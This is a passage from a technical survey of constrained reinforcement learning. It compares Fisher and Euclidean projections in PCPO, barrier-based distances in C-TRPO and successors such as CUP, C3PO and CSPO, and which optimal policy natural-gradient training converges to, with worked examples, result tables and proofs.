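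Suppose the reward is −½‖θ − (1, 1)‖², the limit is θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 0, and H = diag(4, 1). On the boundary, θ = (t, −t), the reward gradient is (1 − t, 1 + t) and the cost gradient is (1, 1). Fisher projection requires 1 − t = 1 + t, which gives t = 0. Euclidean projection requires (1 − t)/4 = 1 + t, which gives t = −0.6. The table also includes results for an ordinary gradient step, which PCPO does not use.

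| Reward step | Projection | Stops at | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | Fisher | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Natural gradient | Euclidean | (−0.6, 0.6) | −1.36 |
| Ordinary gradient | Euclidean | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Ordinary gradient | Fisher | (0.6, −0.6) | −1.36 |

Either distance finds the best acceptable point if both steps use it. Combining a natural-gradient step with Euclidean projection gives a worse result, and the policy leaves the best acceptable point, (0, 0), even if it starts there. The natural-gradient step from that point is proportional to (0.25, 1), and Euclidean projection turns it into a move proportional to (−0.375, 0.375).

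Researchers knew of the problem long before PCPO. Gafni and Bertsekas (1984), in *Two-Metric Projection Methods for Constrained Optimization*, wanted to combine fast, Newton-like steps with Euclidean projection, which takes little computation for many constraint sets. They warned that the combination does not always improve the objective, even with arbitrarily small steps. Their remedy splits the gradient into a part that pushes against the boundary and a part that runs along it, and rescales only the second part. At (−0.6, 0.6) the reward gradient is (1.6, 0.4), which splits into (1, 1) against the boundary and (0.6, −0.6) along it. The corrected step therefore heads towards (0, 0), where the part along the boundary is zero and training stops.

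Thomas, Dabney and colleagues proved a reinforcement learning version of this result in *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*. Natural-gradient steps with Fisher projection stop at the same points as ordinary gradient steps with Euclidean projection. The proof treats the natural gradient as a case of mirror descent, which uses the same metric for the step and the projection.

The numerical example minimizes x₁² + 0.01x₂² − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ over non-negative values that sum to at most 1. The matched methods reach the optimum at about (0.06, 0.94). The mismatched method drifts to the corner (0, 1), where the objective is only slightly higher, at −0.0900 compared with −0.0936.

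Thomas and colleagues also trained a controller for a simulated human arm whose muscles respond to electrical stimulation. They limited the controller's settings to protect the shoulder. Over ten trials of a million episodes each, Euclidean projection ended with a worse average return than Fisher projection. Training without limits scored higher than either, but it ended in the region they had marked as dangerous. This is good evidence for the effect of mismatch, because the two constrained versions used the same learning algorithm and the same acceptable set.

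Yang and colleagues give an example that seems to favour the mismatched version. They maximize 5x₁² − x₂² subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, starting from (0.5, −2). The reward has no upper limit within this set. They report that Fisher projection stopped at a poor point on the boundary, while Euclidean projection escaped and kept improving. They list three stationary points for Fisher projection, but the gradients of the reward and the constraint are parallel only at (0.25, −1.25), where the reward is lowest on the boundary. A small push in either direction along the boundary would let Fisher projection climb away from this point too.

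Whether Euclidean projection gets stuck in this problem depends on H. If H = I, the two versions are identical and share the stationary point. If H = diag(10, 1), the Euclidean version has no stationary point on the boundary. The example shows that satisfying the optimality condition does not guarantee a good policy when the reward is not concave. Yang and colleagues say the example does not show that Euclidean projection is better in general.

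### A selection rule that does not follow

Yang and colleagues also suggest using the singular values of H to choose between the projections. They argue that Euclidean projection improves the objective when the condition number satisfies

κ < 2‖g‖² / (M²δ)

where M bounds how quickly the gradient of the objective can change. The derivation in their supplement contains an error. It starts from the requirement η < 2/M, which is the same as gᵀH⁻¹g > M²δ/2. It then correctly bounds gᵀH⁻¹g by ‖g‖² times the largest singular value of H⁻¹, but substitutes the smallest singular value of H for it. The right substitute is the reciprocal, 1/σ_min(H). With that correction the result is

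σ_min(H) < 2‖g‖² / (M²δ)

which puts no limit on the condition number. A large condition number can even make the original requirement easier to meet. With g = (1, 1), the quantity gᵀH⁻¹g is 2 for H = I and 10,001 for H = diag(1, 0.0001).

The requirement η < 2/M is not enough to guarantee improvement. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, an update with Euclidean projection should improve the reward when η < 2/M and no singular value of H exceeds 1. In the fixed-point example above, M = 1. Suppose H is changed to diag(1, 0.25), so that its largest singular value is 1, and the policy starts at (0, 0). One update moves the policy to (−1.5η, 1.5η) and changes the reward from −1 to −1 − 2.25η², so every step size lowers the reward. The proof fails because it assumes that shrinking the terms of a sum can only move the total in one direction, which is false when the terms have different signs.

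Under the paper's assumptions, Fisher projection guarantees improvement when σ_min(H) > Mη/2. This condition is of little help in choosing a distance, because H often has singular values near zero and updates that fail the condition may still improve the policy. Measuring reward, cost and KL after each update is more informative than the condition number.

### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on four types of task. In the circle task, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe area. In the gather task, it collects green apples and avoids red fruit. In the grid task, the policy controls traffic lights, with a limit on how long they stay red. In the bottleneck task, it controls a group of autonomous vehicles where traffic merges, with a limit on how long human drivers are held up. The circle and gather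 tasks each used a simple point robot and a four-legged "ant", for a total of six experiments with five runs each.

| Experiment | State / action dimensions | Did Euclidean projection have fewer violations? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point circle | 9 / 2 | No | Euclidean fluctuated |
| Point gather | 9 / 2 | No | Euclidean ended lower |
| Ant circle | 32 / 8 | Yes | Euclidean fluctuated but was higher late in training |
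| Ant gather | 32 / 8 | Yes | Euclidean fluctuated |
| Grid | 156 / 4 | Yes | Fisher steadier |
| Bottleneck | 141 / 20 | Yes | Fisher steadier |

The steadier reward under Fisher projection fits the theory, because the correction and the reward step then use the same metric. The violations are harder to explain, since nothing in the geometry implies that Euclidean projection should meet limits better in larger problems. Yang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm estimated H poorly in those problems, so that the Fisher version often moved in a bad direction.

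In another test, the cost limit was zero and the safe area was smaller. Only Fisher projection met the limit with the highest reward. Euclidean projection had widely varying costs in the point-circle task and converged to a poor policy in the point-gather task. The ranking therefore depends on how hard the limit is to meet as well as on the size of the problem. Each experiment had five runs, so small differences could be chance.

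The paper's main comparison is with CPO. Across the tasks, PCPO had on average about 3.5 times fewer violations and 15% more reward. This result concerns the two-step design and does not show which distance is better.

### Errors in the Fisher matrix

In the grid task, Fisher projection broke the limit more often than Trust Region Policy Optimization, which ignores the limit. Yang and colleagues traced this to error in calculating H⁻¹a. A network's Fisher matrix, H, is too large to invert directly, so PCPO and CPO use the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the answer by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Yang and colleagues normally ran ten iterations. With twenty, the error fell and the policy met the limit better.

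Ten iterations are too few when H is badly conditioned. A standard bound on the relative error after n iterations is

2[(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ⁿ

At κ = 100, this bound is about 0.27 after ten iterations and 0.04 after twenty. At κ = 10,000, it is still above 1 after twenty iterations, so it guarantees nothing.

Stopping early also changes which distance the algorithm uses. The first iteration, starting from zero, returns a multiple of a, so a Fisher correction from one iteration points in the Euclidean direction. In the two-parameter example, it would be (−0.5, −0.5) after rescaling to remove the violation, and only a second iteration gives the true Fisher correction. With thousands of parameters, ten iterations give a correction between the two. That correction can still satisfy the linearized limit if the algorithm scales the step correctly. The extra violations therefore probably came from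 moving the policy too far for the linear estimate to hold, or from inconsistent approximations in the scaling.

Sampling adds another source of error. If few of the recorded states reveal the effect of some parameter, the estimated H will understate that effect, and most of the correction will go into that parameter. For example, the true matrix might be diag(100, 1), as before, while the estimate from the data is diag(0.1, 1).

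| Matrix used for the projection | Correction | True local KL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct H | (−0.01, −0.99) | 0.50 |
| Correct H plus I | (−0.02, −0.98) | 0.50 |
| Identity (Euclidean) | (−0.50, −0.50) | 12.6 |
| Wrong H | (−0.91, −0.09) | 41.3 |
| Wrong H plus I | (−0.65, −0.35) | 20.9 |

A badly wrong Fisher matrix does more damage here than ignoring the matrix. The rows with "plus I" show damping, which adds a multiple of the identity to H. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training under several cost limits, mentions damping as a way to keep H invertible. Damping also pulls the correction towards the Euclidean one. In this example, it does almost no harm when the estimate is good and halves the damage when the estimate is bad.

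Yang and colleagues also cut the data for each update to 1% of the original amount, which was 500 samples in some tasks. Their networks for these tasks have over 2,000 weights between the two hidden layers alone, so 500 samples leave much of H poorly measured. Reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both. Their main experiments thus compare Euclidean distance with an approximation to Fisher distance, and the quality of that approximation varies by task. The violations in the larger tasks therefore don't establish that exact Fisher projection is less safe.

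### Several limits

A policy may have to meet more than one cost limit. Yang and colleagues propose projecting the policy onto the acceptable set for each limit in turn until it meets them all. This finds an acceptable policy, but not necessarily the nearest one, and the result can depend on the order of the projections.

Suppose the limits are θ₁ ≤ 0 and θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 0, the distance is Euclidean, and the reward step leaves the policy at (1, 1). Projecting onto the first limit gives (0, 1), and then projecting onto the second gives (−0.5, 0.5), which satisfies both. Starting with the second limit gives (0, 0), which also satisfies both and is nearer to (1, 1). Developers who want the nearest policy under the chosen distance should solve for all the limits together, as CPO's formulation does.

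### Projection without a Fisher matrix

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUP, which keeps PCPO's two steps but needs neither H⁻¹ nor a quadratic approximation to KL, because both steps use ordinary gradient-based optimizers. The first step improves the reward while penalizing the square root of the KL from the old policy. The second minimizes the KL from the intermediate policy plus ν times the estimated excess cost, and CUP raises ν while the policy exceeds its cost limit. The general definition of the projection puts the new policy first in the distance, but the practical algorithm puts it second, which gives forward KL. The order matters little for small updates.

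The paper reports average returns and costs over ten runs in five simulated robot tasks:

| Task | Cost limit | PCPO return / cost | CPO return / cost | CUP return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 91 / 174.8 | 1,030 / 120.8 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper | 83 | 215 / 36.6 | 876 / 76.6 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 38 / 74.4 | 19 / 42.1 | 33 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 962 / 48.7 | 327 / 26.1 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
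| Humanoid circle | 50 | 525 / 50.8 | 238 / 43.6 | 769 / 48.2 |

CUP's average cost was within the limit in all five tasks, while PCPO's exceeded it in four and CPO's in three. PCPO did better in the 2020 paper, where it was the only algorithm to meet the limits in every task. Yang, Ji and colleagues blame the linear and quadratic approximations in PCPO and CPO. That is plausible, but CUP also changes the cost estimates, the optimizer and the method of enforcing the limit, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the distance.

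More recent work has not settled the question either. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes PCPO as a single baseline, alongside CPO and CUP. *CAPSULE* (2026) notes that PCPO's second-order calculations in both steps are computationally demanding and that sampling noise affects CPO. Some researchers continue to extend CPO, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), while others build the cost limit into the distance itself. The 2020 experiments still appear to be the most direct comparison of I and H within PCPO, but they used small networks and an imprecise H.

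Another option is to correct the action probabilities and leave the parameters as they are. *SPoRt* (2025) starts with a base policy and a policy trained for a new task. At each time step, it replaces the task policy's action distribution with the nearest distribution in KL divergence that gives no action more than α times its probability under the base policy. If α = 3, an action with a base probability of 2% can't rise above 6%. The units of the parameters have no effect on this projection. But the system has to solve a small optimization problem at every step, and the uncorrected network may be unsafe without the projection.

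A related mismatch occurs in language-model training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability differs from 1 by more than ε. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) criticizes this rule for treating equal ratios as equal changes, whatever the original probability. Raising a probability from 50% to 60% or from 1% to 1.2% gives the same ratio of 1.2, but the squared Fisher length of the first change is about 100 times that of the second. Relative to their effect on KL, PPO therefore restricts rare tokens much more tightly than common ones.

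## Building the safety limit into the distance

CPO and PCPO measure policy change by KL divergence, which ignores cost, and enforce the cost limit separately. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the limit into the distance. Under their distance, every policy that breaks the limit is infinitely far from every policy inside it, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies. Their algorithm, Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), needs no projection as long as the policy stays safe.

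### Occupancy measures

The construction describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s) π(a | s), summing over time steps t

The expected cost is then J_C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a), and the expected reward has the same form. Both are linear in ρ but not in the action probabilities. (Rewards and costs in this section include the factor 1 − γ.)

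Suppose a robot does harm only if it opens a valve and then starts a pump, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.25. One acceptable policy always opens the valve and then starts the pump 25% of the time. Another opens the valve 25% of the time and always starts the pump after opening it. Averaging their action probabilities gives 62.5% for each action and a harm probability of 0.39, which breaks the limit. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that opens the valve 62.5% of the time and then starts the pump 40% of the time, so the harm probability is 0.25 and stays within the limit. The acceptable set is therefore convex in occupancy measures even when it isn't convex in policies.

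The usual KL-based distance also has a simple origin in this space. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it is the Bregman divergence generated by the negative conditional entropy of actions given states:

Φ_K(ρ) = Σ ρ(s, a) log π(a | s)

The derivative of Φ_K with respect to ρ(s, a) is log π(a | s). Putting this into the Bregman formula gives

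D_K(ρ₁, ρ₂) = Σ ρ₁ log π₁ − Σ ρ₂ log π₂ − Σ (ρ₁ − ρ₂) log π₂ = Σ ρ₁ log(π₁/π₂)

This is the Kakade divergence.

### Adding a barrier

C-TRPO adds a second term to the generating function:

Φ_C(ρ) = Φ_K(ρ) + ω φ(d − Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a))

Here d is the cost limit and ω is a positive barrier weight, which the paper calls β. The function φ is convex, and its slope must become infinitely steep as its argument falls to zero. Milosevic and colleagues give −log x and x log x as examples. (The paper prints the limiting slope as +∞, but for both examples it is −∞.)

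Adding two generating functions adds their Bregman divergences, so D_C = D_K + ωD_φ. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two policies' margins, the amounts by which their costs fall below the limit. With φ = −log, the extra term is

D_φ = −log m₁ + log m₂ + (m₁ − m₂)/m₂ = m₁/m₂ − log(m₁/m₂) − 1

It is zero when the margins are equal and grows without bound as either one approaches zero. It depends only on their ratio, so the units of cost don't matter.

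In a one-dimensional version of the firework example, a model replies with either detailed figures or a general explanation, and at most 10% of its replies may give detailed figures. Each update must keep the distance at or below 0.01, with the new policy as the distance's first argument and ω = 1.

| Current rate of figures | Margin | Highest next rate, KL alone | Highest next rate, KL plus barrier |
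|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points | 4.3% | 2.97% |
| 5% | 5 points | 8.4% | 5.66% |
| 8% | 2 points | 12.1% | 8.27% |
| 9.5% | 0.5 points | 13.9% | 9.57% |

A step constrained only by the KL limit can go from 8% past the safety limit of 10%. CPO would stop that step at exactly 10%. With the barrier, the largest allowed rise shrinks from 0.97 percentage points to 0.07 as the margin to the safety limit falls.

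Near the limit the barrier dominates, and the allowed rise settles at about 13.5% of the remaining margin. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf derive this fixed share for the logarithmic barrier in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025). Always taking the largest allowed step would shrink the margin to a tenth in about 16 updates but never use it up.

### The practical algorithm

The exact distance depends on the new policy's cost, so C-TRPO replaces the true change in cost with A, the same first-order estimate that PCPO uses. If the current margin is m, the surrogate for the barrier term is

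φ(m − A) − φ(m) + φ′(m)A

As in TRPO, the algorithm then approximates the whole divergence by a quadratic. Its matrix is

H_C = H + ω φ″(m) aaᵀ

where H is the Fisher matrix and a is the gradient of expected cost, as before. The second derivative φ″(m) is 1/m² for the logarithmic barrier and 1/m for x log x. The added term lengthens parameter changes that alter the cost and leaves the others as they were.

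The update is θ_new = θ_k + ηH_C⁻¹g, where g is the reward gradient. The Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse gives the predicted rise in cost per unit of η:

aᵀH_C⁻¹g = aᵀH⁻¹g / (1 + ω φ″(m) aᵀH⁻¹a)

The predicted rise in cost approaches zero as the margin does, and the step turns until it runs along the boundary. In that limit, it points in the same direction as the steps from CPO and the Fisher version of PCPO. In the earlier two-parameter example, with H = diag(100, 1) and a = (1, 1), a logarithmic barrier with ω = 1 divides the predicted rise by about 2 at a margin of 1, and by 102 at a margin of 0.1. The quadratic is symmetric, so it also shortens steps that would lower the cost.

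Finally, a line search shrinks the step until the surrogate divergence is at most δ. The update requires no more computation than CPO's, and it has a single quadratic constraint, while CPO has both a quadratic and a linear one.

When the policy's estimated cost exceeds the limit, the barrier is undefined and C-TRPO switches to a recovery step like CPO's. A policy that has just re-entered the acceptable set could get stuck at the edge, so in the experiments recovery continued until the cost fell to 80% of the limit.

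The experiments used x log x, which performed better than −log but is a weaker barrier in this algorithm. With the new policy as the first argument, the x log x surrogate equals m, a finite value, when the new policy is exactly at the limit. Once ωm is less than δ, the barrier term alone no longer keeps the policy off the limit. The algorithm still treats anything beyond the limit as infinitely far away, which amounts to a separate cutoff like CPO's. The x log x term also depends on the units of cost, since doubling every cost doubles the term.

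### What the guarantees cover

With exact costs and exact solutions to each trust-region problem, training that starts from a safe policy never breaks the limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove a similar result for the continuous-time version of the method, Constrained Natural Policy Gradient (C-NPG), which follows

dθ/dt = G_C(θ)⁺ ∇J(θ)

where G_C is the exact counterpart of H_C and the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse. Parameters that start in the acceptable set stay there. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, and a model that can represent every policy and move it in every direction. A table with separate parameters for every state and action meets this last condition, but an ordinary neural network need not.

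The practical algorithm takes finite steps and ignores the change in which states the policy visits. Milosevic and colleagues bound the resulting cost by

J_C(π_new) ≤ J_C(π_k) + A + √(2δ′)·γε / (1 − γ), with δ′ = δ − ω × (surrogate barrier term)

where ε has the same meaning as before. The surrogate keeps the first two terms within the limit but doesn't control the third, so an update can break the limit even when A is exact. CPO's bound has the same form with δ in place of the smaller δ′. As ω approaches zero, C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's.

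Estimation error weakens the protection further. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy's true cost is 24.5, but a sample happens to give an estimate of 20. The estimated margin is then 5, when the true margin is 0.5. The logarithmic barrier allows the cost to rise by 13.5% of the estimated margin, or 0.67, which is enough to take the true cost above 25. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates in one task, violations during training increased with the noise.

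How an algorithm estimates advantages also matters. In *SB-TRPO*'s car-goal task, replacing Monte Carlo estimates with generalized advantage estimation, which C-TRPO also uses, lowered the probability of safe behaviour from 0.66 to 0.40 and raised reward from 1.4 to 5.9. *ProSh* (2025) objects to CPO and similar trust-region methods because they don't formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training. The objection applies equally to C-TRPO as implemented.

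### Where training ends, and why a fixed barrier ends elsewhere

Under the same assumptions, C-NPG converges to the highest reward available within the limit. If several safe policies earn that reward, Milosevic and colleagues prove that training reaches the policy π* that minimizes D_C(π*, π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. Training therefore projects the starting policy onto the set of optimal safe policies, just as natural gradient flow without a limit projects it onto the set of optimal policies. With several cost limits, each has its own barrier term, and the final policy reaches only as many limits as it must to be optimal.

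Often every optimal policy uses up its whole cost allowance. With φ = −log, D_C is then infinite for all of them, so the selection rule doesn't pick one out. With φ = x log x, the barrier term has the same finite value for all of them, so the Kakade divergence determines which one is selected.

Mirror descent can converge even when the divergence in its standard error bound is infinite. De Marchi, Malitsky and Taylor (2026), in *Mirror descent algorithms with logarithmic barriers*, study convex problems where that divergence is infinite. They use a different proof to show that the error shrinks in proportion to (log k)/k after k steps of constant size, and they construct an example where this rate can't be improved.

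A fixed barrier penalty behaves differently, because it changes the objective. Suppose that in the firework example reward equals the rate p of detailed figures. The best safe policy has p = 10%. With a fixed barrier of weight 0.02, training instead maximizes

p + 0.02 log(0.1 − p)

The derivative is zero at p = 8%, so training stops two percentage points short of the limit however long it runs. A smaller weight narrows the gap but makes the barrier steeper near the limit. De Marchi and colleagues quote a general bound for interior-point methods, which use such barriers. Here the gap equals that bound.

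C-TRPO's barrier term measures change from the current policy, so it is zero when the policy doesn't change and doesn't permanently pull the policy away from the limit. In the same example, if the rate of figures starts at 2% and we ignore the KL term, C-NPG with a logarithmic barrier and ω = 1 has a margin of 1/(t + 12.5) at time t. The rate reaches 9.1% at t = 100 and 9.9% at t = 1,000.

Each policy on this path maximizes reward minus a penalty, D_C(π, π₀)/t, that fades as training goes on. Optimization researchers call this the central path. Milosevic and colleagues argue that following it also helps neural networks, because a policy that reaches the boundary too early may settle at a poor local optimum.

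### Returns and violations

Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems. The four locomotion tasks reward distance travelled and penalize high speed, and the four navigation tasks penalize entering unsafe states. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25.

Their main safety measure is cost regret, the total amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit over all K updates:

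Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), summing over k = 0, …, K − 1

Savings in one update don't cancel violations in another. The table gives final return and cost regret, with TRPO-Lagrangian representing the Lagrangian methods.

| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 / 244 | 3,107 / 1,324 | 1,710 / 251 | 3,002 / 2,774 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,834 / 105 | 2,824 / 1,142 | 1,228 / 81 | 2,879 / 2,547 |
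| Humanoid | 5,513 / 186 | 5,570 / 117 | 4,632 / 56 | 5,327 / 1,110 |
| Hopper | 1,669 / 1,056 | 1,696 / 3,568 | 1,285 / 1,423 | 701 / 6,076 |
| Car button | 1.0 / 6,300 | 1.1 / 6,067 | 0.1 / 7,334 | 0.0 / 10,343 |
| Point goal | 20.9 / 2,460 | 20.4 / 2,532 | 18.8 / 2,674 | 18.5 / 4,095 |
| Racecar circle | 30.3 / 1,466 | 29.8 / 2,247 | 6.9 / 4,060 | 34.6 / 4,890 |
| Point push | 0.9 / 2,626 | 0.7 / 2,701 | 1.3 / 1,825 | 2.7 / 2,828 |

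C-TRPO had about the same return as CPO in all eight tasks. Its regret was much lower in four tasks, but close to CPO's in three of the four navigation tasks. PCPO often had similar regret to C-TRPO, but its return was usually much lower. C-TRPO had less regret than both TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian in all eight tasks. Another Lagrangian method, CPPO-PID, had less regret than C-TRPO in three navigation tasks, but its return was far lower in two of them.

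These results fall well short of the ideal guarantee. C-TRPO's regret was above zero in every task, and its average final cost exceeded 25 in three: car button (36.8), point goal (29.6) and point push (27.1). CPO's average final cost exceeded 25 in five tasks.

Milosevic and colleagues ran C-TRPO and CPO with and without the 80% threshold to test whether the recovery rule explained C-TRPO's improvement over CPO. The threshold reduced violations for both, but C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it. This is good evidence that the modified distance helps.

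The evidence on fixed barriers is less clear. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which uses a fixed logarithmic barrier, had a return of only 1.5 in the racecar task. Barrier bias should have left its final cost well below the limit, but that cost was 24.6, so something else probably caused the low return.

### Successors and an independent test

C-TRPO inherits TRPO's expensive updates and has no barrier to work with outside the acceptable set. Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), from the same researchers, addresses both problems by adding one term to PPO's loss:

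κ·max(0, A − wm)

The term penalizes any estimated cost rise beyond a fraction w of the margin, as the logarithmic barrier does. If the policy is over the limit, the term instead penalizes it for failing to remove the whole excess. In a convex problem, a large enough κ gives exactly the same solution as a strict limit on the rise.

Milosevic and colleagues used w = 0.05 and κ = 30 on the same eight tasks. C3PO finished well inside the cost limit in most of them, but its final cost was 53.4 in car button and 37.9 in point goal, both higher than C-TRPO's. In point push it earned a reward of 4.5, compared with 1.0 for C-TRPO, at a lower cost. C3PO's simpler update therefore doesn't reliably control cost more tightly.

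*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reran C-TRPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with five seeds and a limit of 25. C-TRPO met the limit in all five locomotion tasks and in point goal, but not in car button (34.8), car goal (28.3) or point button (28.9). CPO's costs there were slightly lower. Together with the original results, this suggests that the barrier helps mainly in locomotion.

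Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, leaves the distance unchanged. It adds a penalty only when the policy breaks the limit, scaled by the Euclidean distance in parameter space back to the boundary. CSPO met the limit in all nine tasks and earned more reward than C-TRPO in eight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because CSPO builds on PPO and its main parameter was set separately for locomotion and navigation. But it shows that an algorithm can control cost well without a barrier in the distance. Belouadah and colleagues suggest replacing the Euclidean norm with the Fisher metric next.

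## Which of several equally good policies training reaches

Developers can also train for safety through the reward alone, with no barrier, projection or penalty. Suppose they give a reward of 1 to every acceptable reply and 0 to the rest. Every policy that gives only acceptable replies is then optimal. Which one training reaches depends on the starting policy and on how the optimizer measures its steps.

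### Three replies and three endpoints

For example, a model might give three replies with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the replies earn rewards of 0, 1 and 1. Any policy that never gives the first reply is optimal.

Natural gradient with very small steps changes each reply's probability p at the rate p(r − r̄), where r is the reply's reward and r̄ is the current average reward. After time t, each probability is proportional to its initial value times exp(rt). Replies 2 and 3 have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 1, and training ends at (0, 0.75, 0.25).

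Euclidean projected gradient updates the probabilities directly. The gradient is (0, 1, 1), and subtracting its mean keeps the total probability at 1, which leaves (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Replies 2 and 3 therefore gain equal amounts. Reply 1 reaches zero at t = 0.9, and training ends at (0, 0.6, 0.4).

Most models store neither probabilities nor natural coordinates. A softmax policy has a number θ for each reply, called a logit, and sets p = w/W, where w = exp(θ) and W is the sum of the three weights. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient with respect to these logits, which for a single step is p(r − r̄). Since r̄ = 1 − p₁ here, plain gradient ascent follows

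dθ₁/dt = −p₁(1 − p₁), dθ₂/dt = p₁p₂, dθ₃/dt = p₁p₃

Two quantities stay constant along this path. The three rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits doesn't change, and neither does the product w₁w₂w₃. The other constant comes from the inverse weights:

d(1/w₂)/dt = −(1/w₂) p₁p₂ = −p₁/W

The inverse weight 1/w₃ has the same derivative, so 1/w₂ − 1/w₃ keeps its initial value. With the initial probabilities as weights, that value is 1/0.3 − 1/0.1 ≈ −6.67. So 1/w₃ is always above 6.67, and w₃ is below 0.15.

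The weight w₂ grows without limit. If it stayed bounded, W would too, and the constant product would keep w₁ above some positive number, so the probability of reply 1 could not approach zero. But it must approach zero for training to reach the maximum reward, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that plain softmax gradient ascent with small enough steps reaches that maximum. Since w₃ stays below 0.15 while w₂ grows, training ends at (0, 1, 0).

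| Reply 1 has fallen to | Natural gradient: replies 2 / 3 | Euclidean: replies 2 / 3 | Plain gradient on logits: replies 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.5% / 22.5% | 55% / 35% | 80% / 10% |
| 1% | 74.3% / 24.8% | 59.5% / 39.5% | 95% / 4% |
| 0% | 75% / 25% | 60% / 40% | 100% / 0% |

The first two methods each end at the optimal policy nearest the start under their own distance. Plain gradient ascent on logits ends at an optimal policy that isn't the nearest under either distance. That policy's reverse KL from the start is 1.20, compared with 0.92 for the natural-gradient endpoint, and its Euclidean distance is 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the Euclidean endpoint.

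By the same argument, in any one-step problem with tied best replies, the one that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability. A slight lead is enough in the limit, though not in practice. If three replies start at probabilities 0.6, 0.201 and 0.199, and the last two are tied for best, those two still have about 51% and 48% when the first has fallen to 1%.

This jump at a tie also means that training cannot always minimize a divergence that is continuous in the starting policy and both continuous and strictly convex in the final one. If it did, continuity would make both pure policies at least as near as the even mixture at an exact tie, but strict convexity makes the mixture nearer.

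### The theorem for natural gradient

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved the general result for natural gradient. They consider natural policy gradient flow, which is natural-gradient training with infinitely small steps. The problem must have finitely many states and actions, the starting policy π₀ must give every action some probability, and every state must keep a positive visiting frequency. At each time t, the policy is then

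π_t = the maximizer of J(π) − (1/t) D_K(π, π₀)

where D_K is the Kakade divergence and J includes the factor 1 − γ, as in the previous section. As t grows, π_t converges to the optimal policy with the smallest D_K(π, π₀).

The proof has to use occupancy measures ρ instead of policies because the Kakade divergence is not a Bregman divergence between policies. Occupancy measures form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the reward r·ρ is linear, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Switching to occupancy measures doesn't change the flow, because the Kakade metric on policies matches the metric that the generating function Φ_K defines on occupancy measures.

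In this space the flow has a simple form. Along every direction that stays within the polytope,

d/dt ∇Φ_K(ρ_t) = r, and therefore ∇Φ_K(ρ_t) − ∇Φ_K(ρ₀) = t r

The second equation is also the optimality condition for maximizing r·ρ − (1/t) D(ρ, ρ₀), where D is the Bregman divergence of Φ_K. This gives the formula for π_t. Now compare ρ_t with any optimal ρ′. Because ρ_t maximizes the penalized objective,

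r·ρ_t − (1/t) D(ρ_t, ρ₀) ≥ r·ρ′ − (1/t) D(ρ′, ρ₀)

The reward of ρ_t falls short of the optimum by at most D(ρ′, ρ₀)/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Since ρ′ has at least as much reward as ρ_t, the inequality also implies that D(ρ_t, ρ₀) ≤ D(ρ′, ρ₀). The limit is therefore optimal and no farther from the start than any other optimal policy. By strict convexity, there is only one such policy.

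The formula for π_t shows that stopping early is equivalent to adding a penalty: running the flow for time t gives the same policy as reverse-KL-penalized training with β = 1/t. In the three-reply example, t = 5 corresponds to β = 0.2, and both methods leave reply 1 with a probability of 1%. The penalty reduces the reward by 0.01 here, while an older general bound, β times the divergence of the nearest optimal policy, would allow a loss of 0.18. Müller and Cayci show that the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the smallest amount of reward that a suboptimal action loses.

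### When actions have later consequences

In a one-step problem, the theorem amounts to removing the bad replies and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. KL projection onto a complete ban does the same. Problems with several steps are more complicated because the Kakade divergence weights each state by how often the final policy visits it.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt directly, for a reward of 0.9, or first ask a clarifying question. After a question, a good answer earns 1 and a bad one earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, a question followed by a good answer is also worth 0.9. The model starts by asking half the time, but only 10% of its answers after a question are good. (A few conversations begin after the question, so the model visits both states under any policy.)

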